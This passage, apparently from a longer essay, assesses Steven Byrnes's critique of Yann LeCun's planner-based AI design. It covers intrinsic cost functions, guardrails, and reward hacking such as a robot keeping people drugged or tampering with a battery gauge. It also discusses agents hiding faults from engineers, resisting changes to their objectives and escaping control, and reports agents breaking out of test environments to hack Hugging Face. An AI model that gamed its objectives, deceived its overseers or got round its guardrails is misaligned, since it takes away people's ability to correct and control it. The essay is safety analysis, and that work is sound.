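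*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes one of the usual claims about instrumental convergence, that a rational agent will preserve its goals. It argues that abandoning a goal doesn't mean failing to take the means to any goal the agent still has. That may be right about rationality, but LeCun's planner scores every plan with the cost function it has now. If it predicts that engineers will change that function tomorrow, and that it will then do worse by the current one, it will give a bad score to any plan that lets them make the change.

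Engineers could leave out hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes replies that an agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and that useful goals have the same effect as those drives. An agent with the goal of designing a better solar cell would also do better with more money, more computers and no off switch.

Treating agents well might not make them kind in return. Byrnes points out that sociopaths feel hunger and pain too, yet kindness doesn't make them kind, though they may cooperate for as long as it benefits them. He concludes that the agent would need concern for people as a goal in itself.

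### Writing a cost for concern

LeCun's paper suggests that the agent could find human company and praise rewarding, and human pain unpleasant. Byrnes tried to work out how engineers would code this. They might record video from a robot and pay people to score each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether anyone nearby is joyful, is praising the robot or is in pain. They would then train a neural network to predict the combined score for any new frame, freeze the network and put it into the intrinsic cost.

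Suppose a robot straps people to beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin, and they deliriously thank it for continuing the drip. The robot has company, joy and praise, and nobody is in pain, so it might score almost perfectly. Byrnes thinks some failure of this general kind is likely, though he doesn't predict this exact one.

Byrnes had to guess the method because LeCun didn't describe one. LeCun could also choose better questions, such as whether anyone is there against their will, which would count heavily against the straps. But that question covers a case somebody has already thought of. Byrnes claims more generally that nobody knows how to write any intrinsic cost that gives a strong reason to expect an agent that can do research as well as a human to care about people or obey them.

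He thinks a solution probably exists, because the human brain has one. In *Foom & Doom 2*, from June 2025, he guesses that the genome builds compassion and respect for norms into people with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. Programmers would also have an advantage over evolution, because they could choose an agent's basic drives directly. But he concedes that becoming kind may also require growing up in a human body, among other people and at human speed, and engineers could hardly arrange that for an AI.

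Byrnes compares LeCun's paper to a plan for breeding a new intelligent species that leaves its feelings toward humans for later. LeCun's defenders could say that it is unfair to single out the intrinsic cost, since a vision paper is sketchy about everything. But Byrnes would stop the rest of the work until somebody had figured out how to make the agents care about humans. Otherwise researchers might discover, and perhaps publish, a recipe for powerful and callous agents before anyone had one for friendly agents.

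The comparison is fair for a human-level planner but premature for a robot that moves cups. So far, researchers have mostly built the planner first and added safety measures later. The best-known robot arms have no guardrails, and Kim and colleagues built their careful parking system afterwards.

### Two chances to generalise wrongly

Even with better questions, the agent would still rely on learned estimates in two places. The network that scores concern has to score scenes unlike any the human raters saw, and the critic, which estimates future costs, has to evaluate plans unlike any the agent has tried. Byrnes thinks the planner makes both tasks harder, because it searches for whatever gets the best score, even if that score is wrong.

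He imagines a robot that watches films of happy people because its scoring network can't distinguish a film from a real scene. The robot starts making its own films and discovers that certain odd textures score higher than any real scene would. If people want to switch the films off, the robot has a reason to stop them.

Something similar happens with image classifiers. *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (Byrnes, July 2026) cites a 2015 experiment in which Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka searched for the images that a classifier would score most highly. The images were bizarre, even though the search had to keep neighbouring pixels similar. Without that rule, they looked like random static.

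A commenter on Byrnes's 2023 critique pointed out that LeCun's intrinsic cost would take the world model's summaries as input instead of raw video. This could help, since a good summary might distinguish a film from a real person. But people can score a video frame much more easily than a list of numbers. If the agent notices that somebody is physically comfortable but distressed, the right score may depend on whether the numbers represent the comfort or the distress.

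The summaries also change as the world model learns, while the intrinsic cost is supposed to stay fixed. Suppose one number in the summary tracks how close a person's hand is, and engineers write a guardrail that reads it. After another year of learning, that number might track something else, and the guardrail would misread it even though its code hadn't changed.

Leventov replied that the world model could learn slowly enough for the guardrails, the monitoring and people's understanding to keep up. He thought its higher levels might have to stay almost unchanged for five years at a time. That would probably work, but a company that did it would be at a serious disadvantage to competitors with newer models.

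The critic may be less of a problem than the scoring network, because the agent depends on the critic mainly to judge what happens after the plan ends. LeCun's planner applies the fixed cost directly to every situation it predicts, so a guardrail can affect the agent's plans before the agent has ever broken it. In many other learning agents, a penalty doesn't affect plans until the agent has experienced it.

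In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes concedes that an agent that keeps learning will correct its critic after each mistake, so bad generalisation matters mostly when the agent can't undo an action or avoids the experience that would correct it. One action it can't undo is making a permanent change to its own cost function. A permanent loss of human control can't be undone either, so the concession gives little reason to worry less about catastrophe.

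Engineers could add a penalty for anything unfamiliar. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but a strong penalty would also keep the agent from having new ideas. He expects disappointed companies to lower the penalty until the original problem returns. That seems plausible for an AI scientist, but a factory controller rarely needs to be original, so its penalty could probably stay high.

### How search finds a guardrail's mistakes

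Suppose that a planner considers a million plans for a task, and 10,000 of them are unsafe. The guardrail wrongly passes one in every thousand unsafe plans, so ten get through, along with all 990,000 safe ones. If the agent picked one of the passing plans at random, it would pick an unsafe one about once in 99,000 times. (All the numbers here are inventions.)

But a planner picks the plan with the best task score. If the unsafe plans score no better than the safe ones, the odds of picking an unsafe one stay at one in 99,000. Unsafe plans are often shortcuts, though. If a shortcut like that scores best in one task out of five, the agent acts unsafely in all of those tasks. That is almost 20,000 times as often as with a random choice, although the guardrail is just as accurate.

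A better guardrail helps, but a larger search can cancel the improvement:

| Plans considered | Unsafe plans the guardrail misses | Average number of unsafe plans that pass | Chance that a random pick is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 99,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 1 in 99 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 10 | 1 in 99 million |

With a billion plans, the planner again has ten unsafe ones to choose from, even though the guardrail is a thousand times better. A company that tested the guardrail on randomly chosen plans would find it almost perfect and could badly underestimate the danger.

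Engineers could make the planner search less hard. Suppose it picked at random from the best 1% of the passing plans, or about 9,900 plans. Even if all ten unsafe plans were in that group, the agent would choose an unsafe plan once in 990 tasks instead of once in five.

Developers already do something similar when they train language models on human feedback. They often limit how far a model can move from what it learned from text, because without a limit it may produce nonsense that scores well, such as one word repeated over and over. Byrnes doubts that the same restraint would work for a powerful planner, which gets its ability from searching hard. He is probably right about very difficult tasks, where so few plans succeed that even most of the best 1% would fail. For ordinary tasks, the restraint might reduce performance only slightly.

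The example treats the guardrail's mistakes as scattered at random. In practice they may cluster around a kind of shortcut that the guardrail doesn't recognise. Small improvements to a plan could then lead a planner straight to the cluster, but engineers who found the cluster first could remove many mistakes with one fix.

### Evidence from learned models

Software has exploited badly chosen objectives in many recorded cases. The 2026 FAQ describes a program that evolved to win at five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. It played moves so far away that its opponent crashed, and it won by default. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, a boat scored points by spinning in circles while on fire instead of finishing the race. People had written these objectives themselves, so people can't necessarily foresee the consequences of an objective they can read.

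Newer evidence on planners that use a learned world model comes from *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (Cheung and He, 2026). Cheung and He tested the common assumption that a world model that predicts the next moment better will also plan better. They further trained LeWorldModel, the small JEPA planner built by Maes and colleagues, and measured its predictions and planning after each of five rounds.

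In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, the first round cut the prediction error by 32% and raised the success rate from 90% to 94.4%. The next four rounds reduced the error further but barely changed the success rate. Across the fifteen versions from those five rounds, prediction error and success were almost uncorrelated (a correlation of −0.010). In a task of moving between two rooms, extra training cut the error by 93% but changed the success rate by less than a percentage point.

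Each evaluation used only 50 test situations, so differences of a few percentage points could easily be noise. The researchers also found that the same model's success could vary by up to 26 points with the evaluation's random seeds, so they might have missed a weak relationship. Even so, a company shouldn't assume that a planner is safer because its average prediction error has fallen. That average measures single-step predictions in familiar situations, while a planner relies on many predictions in a row, often for actions that are rare in the training data.

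Cheung and He also found that the original model did worse where it had less data. It succeeded in 80% of attempts that started in the least familiar parts of the workspace and 100% of those from the most familiar parts. This supports Byrnes's worry about unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't show that the planner was seeking out its model's mistakes.

When Kim and colleagues stopped allowing for prediction errors in their parking experiment, some unsafe episodes returned. So engineers can defend against ordinary errors, at least when they can measure them in advance. But nobody has built a guardrail against deception for this kind of planner, so nobody has measured such a guardrail's errors.

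### Simple rules and later corrections

Geoffrey Hinton has proposed giving AI something like a maternal instinct. LeCun called this a simplified version of what he had been saying for years, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. LeCun's main guardrails are empathy and submission to humans. He would add many simple, low-level guardrails, such as "Don't run people over", according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*.

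The low-level rules are the most convincing part of this. Engineers can define running somebody over, measure the distance to each pedestrian and test the rule in a simulator. A large set of such rules could also be stronger than any one of them. Suppose a dangerous plan would break five rules, and each check misses one violation in a thousand. If the checks failed independently, all five would miss the plan only once in a million billion times.

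The five checks wouldn't be fully independent, because they would all rely on predictions from the same world model. If the model wrongly predicted that a plan was harmless, every check could pass it. Simple rules also work best against physical harm; a rule about pedestrians, for example, wouldn't stop a planner from bribing an official.

LeCun presumably means submission and empathy to cover the rest, but these are much harder to define. If a guardrail penalises the agent for disobeying orders, the agent can avoid the penalty by making sure nobody can give it unwelcome orders. A guardrail for empathy has the same problem as the heroin drip.

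LeCun also expects engineers to correct their mistakes by adding terms to the objective. In the 2019 argument, as the French site Parlons Futur reproduces it, he compared these additions to the education and laws that shape people's objectives.

Byrnes agrees that this works today. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, from April 2025, he describes what he calls the usual debugging loop, in which engineers train an agent, watch what it does, and change the objective or the training if they don't like the result. They could reward the burning boat, for example, for passing markers along the course. He expects companies to make a lot of money this way for quite a while.

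Byrnes thinks the loop fails once an agent plans well enough to predict what the engineers will do. If they would change its objective if they saw a fault, the agent has a reason to hide the fault until they can no longer do anything about it. He says this is the same kind of planning as packing a lunch in case the cafeteria is closed.

LeCun could answer that weaker agents will come first, and that engineers will catch their faults because these agents will be bad at hiding them. Byrnes accepts this for the sake of argument in the 2026 FAQ, which names AMI Labs among the companies trying to build AI in this dangerous way. But he doubts that catching a fault would show anyone how to fix it. He says that every agent of this type so far has been indifferent to people, and that decades of experience with them haven't produced a solution.

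This argument is hasty, because a tic-tac-toe program doesn't know that people exist, so nobody could have learned from it how to make a program care about them. A planner with a detailed model of people would be much more useful to study. Byrnes is more persuasive about what happens after engineers catch a fault. If they penalise an agent for deceiving them, it may learn either not to deceive or not to get caught, and the engineers may not be able to tell which from its behaviour alone.

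The comparison with education and laws isn't very reassuring either. They work on people who mostly have some concern for others already and can't overpower the police. Byrnes mentions psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about others and only made them better at faking it.

### Cohen and colleagues on long-term planning

*Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a short article in Science, makes the case about testing more generally. Cohen, Kolt and three co-authors, including Bengio and Russell (2024), consider an advanced system whose objective is to maximise a reward that people can withhold. Such a system has a strong incentive to take people "out of the loop" if it gets the chance. They say long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and escape control.

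Michael Cohen, the lead author, explained the argument on a Center for AI Policy podcast. By the article's definition, a long-term planning agent is designed to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period. A human-level version of LeCun's planner would fit this definition, but today's JEPA robots would not, because they plan over seconds or minutes.

Engineers can't safely test such an agent by giving it a real opportunity to take over, because it might succeed. They could give it a fake opportunity instead, but Cohen thinks this would work only until an agent was clever enough to recognise the test. Even if years of research and hundreds of papers had shown that the method worked on weaker agents, those results would not apply to that agent.

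The article therefore proposes banning developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and having governments strictly control the resources needed to build them. Cohen would relax the ban if researchers found a way to verify that an agent was safe. The proposal depends on measuring capability by some proxy, which would be hard if powerful planners turned out to need as little computing power as today's JEPA models.

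Cohen thinks some possible long-term planning agents would be "not only benign but magnificent", but that nobody knows how to make one. He has also designed an agent that would be safer because its reward would depend only on what happened inside a sealed room before the door opened, though it would be inconvenient for many jobs. LeCun could similarly limit how far ahead his system plans, but that would rule out the long plans he thinks human-level AI needs.

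The part about withholding reward also fits LeCun's design less well than an ordinary reward-maximiser, because his planner scores predicted situations with its own fixed cost and doesn't wait for a person to approve. However, the intrinsic cost would depend on sensor readings and summaries, and an agent might still be able to lower it by falsifying them. For example, a robot whose cost rises as its battery gauge falls could lower the cost by tampering with the gauge.

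### Rewards that adapt to the user

LeCun wants a fixed intrinsic cost. David Silver, who now runs Ineffable Intelligence, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, have proposed almost the opposite for agents that learn mainly from experience. In their chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they suggest a reward that a neural network adjusts to suit the user. If a user asks for help getting fit, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked, and the user's satisfaction would help correct the formula.

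Byrnes's reply is similar to his critique of LeCun. If a wearable tracker counts the user's steps, the agent can raise the count by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker, or it could threaten to kill the user unless they exercise. An agent with five years to help somebody learn Spanish might bribe the examiner, or gather as much money as possible in case it becomes useful.

Silver's answer to such examples, given on a podcast, is that an agent that understood people's distress would change course as soon as it began to upset them, though he didn't claim to have a complete solution. Byrnes replies that an agent rewarded for signs of happiness can also get its reward by forcing people to show those signs, or by changing people so that they do. He adds that choosing flexibly among a hundred possible reward signals doesn't help if every combination is dangerous.

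A fixed cost may be wrong for situations that its designers didn't foresee, while a cost that adapts to people's reactions gives the agent a reason to control those reactions. Making the intrinsic cost immutable, as LeCun proposes, avoids the second problem only if he gives up most of the later corrections he also wants.

Byrnes's examples of forced exercise and stolen money depend on an agent being able to do these things and having no effective guardrail against them. They don't show that every combination of rewards and guardrails would fail. But neither LeCun nor Silver has published a specific combination, though Byrnes has asked both for one.

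### Doing exactly what people ask

In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face. LeCun told Fortune that they were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", as Constantin also reports. But OpenAI presumably didn't want its agents to attack another company. If LeCun is right, an agent can follow its objective perfectly and still do something its makers never intended. He promises that his own planner "can do nothing else" but pursue its objective within its guardrails. That obedience would not by itself have prevented the attack, because by his account OpenAI's agents were already obedient.

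He would say that his design adds the guardrails these agents lacked. A good rule against breaking into other people's computers might well have stopped them. But the test environments were also meant to limit what the agents could do, and the engineers who built them made mistakes. Programmers who write guardrails will make mistakes too, and a planner that searches millions of plans is likely to find some of them.

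### Habits learned from human text

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on language models, so learning from human writing does not guarantee good behaviour. But Byrnes thinks it has made language models much safer than planners would be.

In *Foom & Doom 2* he asks why an AI system takes a particular step in a clever plan. For a language model, he says, 99% of the answer is that a person might have written the same thing in similar circumstances. The brain-like agents he expects would plan as LeCun's would, and he says they would take the step because their rewards led them to prefer the plan it belongs to.

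When people write something kind, they usually mean it and don't turn on the reader as soon as circumstances change. A model that imitates them tends to pick up the same pattern. Training on human feedback then removes much of the model's rude and incoherent behaviour. This training can't distinguish sincere kindness from feigned kindness, but the model already has far more of the sincere kind when the training begins.

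A planner that watches people learns only facts about them. In an example from Byrnes, an agent sees a man called Ahmed queuing for ice cream. It can learn that he wants ice cream and that people who join the queue get some, but it has no reason to join unless it already wants ice cream. Similarly, it could learn exactly what frightens people without acquiring any reason not to frighten them.

Bengio and colleagues emphasise the bad motives in human writing, such as self-preservation, while Byrnes emphasises the good ones. Human writing contains both, so both views could be right. A planner trained only on video would probably learn little of either. That could make it safer while its abilities are modest, when it has few opportunities to gain power and inherited vanity or spite would do more harm than a lack of kindness. At human level, the missing kindness might matter more, because instrumental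 convergence would give the planner a reason to seek power even without bad human motives.

The 99% figure is a guess from 2025, which Byrnes illustrates with made-up numbers. Before training, a model might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a correct proof of a difficult theorem. Learning from text raises this to 0.1%, human feedback to 1%, and practice on problems with checkable answers to 30%. Measured in orders of magnitude, almost all of the improvement comes from learning from text.

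But the last stage of training rewards a model for succeeding by any means. Byrnes cited reports that the reasoning models of the time lied and cheated much more than earlier ones, and warned that the danger would grow if companies relied more on such training. So in 2035 the relevant comparison may be between a planner and a language model that has lost many of its human habits.

Cohen has a similar view. He told the Center for AI Policy that a better imitation of a person just becomes more like a person, and called chatbots trained on human feedback an "unholy hybrid" of imitation and reward-seeking. If LeCun's planner is closer to pure reward-seeking, replacing language models with it would remove the imitation, which Cohen and Byrnes consider the safest part.

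### Reasoning that people can read

Language models also write out much of their reasoning in words. If an agent is working out how to cheat on a test, someone who reads its notes may catch it. LeCun's planner would instead compare long lists of numbers, which he thinks is how people do most of their thinking. Nobody could read the planner's reasoning, just as nobody can read a person's thoughts.

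The loss may be smaller than it looks, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. Researchers have put hints in questions and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it. A model could also learn to leave suspicious reasoning out of what it writes if its developers penalized it for writing such reasoning down.

A planner has some readable parts of its own. Engineers would know which component predicts the future and which scores it, and Byrnes thinks this would really help in designing safeguards. Cheung and He trained a separate network to turn LeWorldModel's predicted summaries into physical quantities, such as the position of a block. A similar network could show people, before a robot moves, where it expects objects to be.

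Such a translation can be unreliable. On a 3D task with a cube, Cheung and He found that almost all the error they measured was present before the predictor ran, so it came from the summaries or the translation. Leventov has suggested going further and training networks to describe a planner's summaries in words, but he admits that he doesn't know how to begin that training.

If such a translator worked, people could read a planner's predictions even though it didn't reason in words. But a planner trained only on video would have learned few or no connections between its internal activity and language. Researchers could teach a translator about cups by showing it summaries of cups paired with captions. To teach it to recognise a plan to deceive an inspector, they would first need to identify examples of such plans by some other means.
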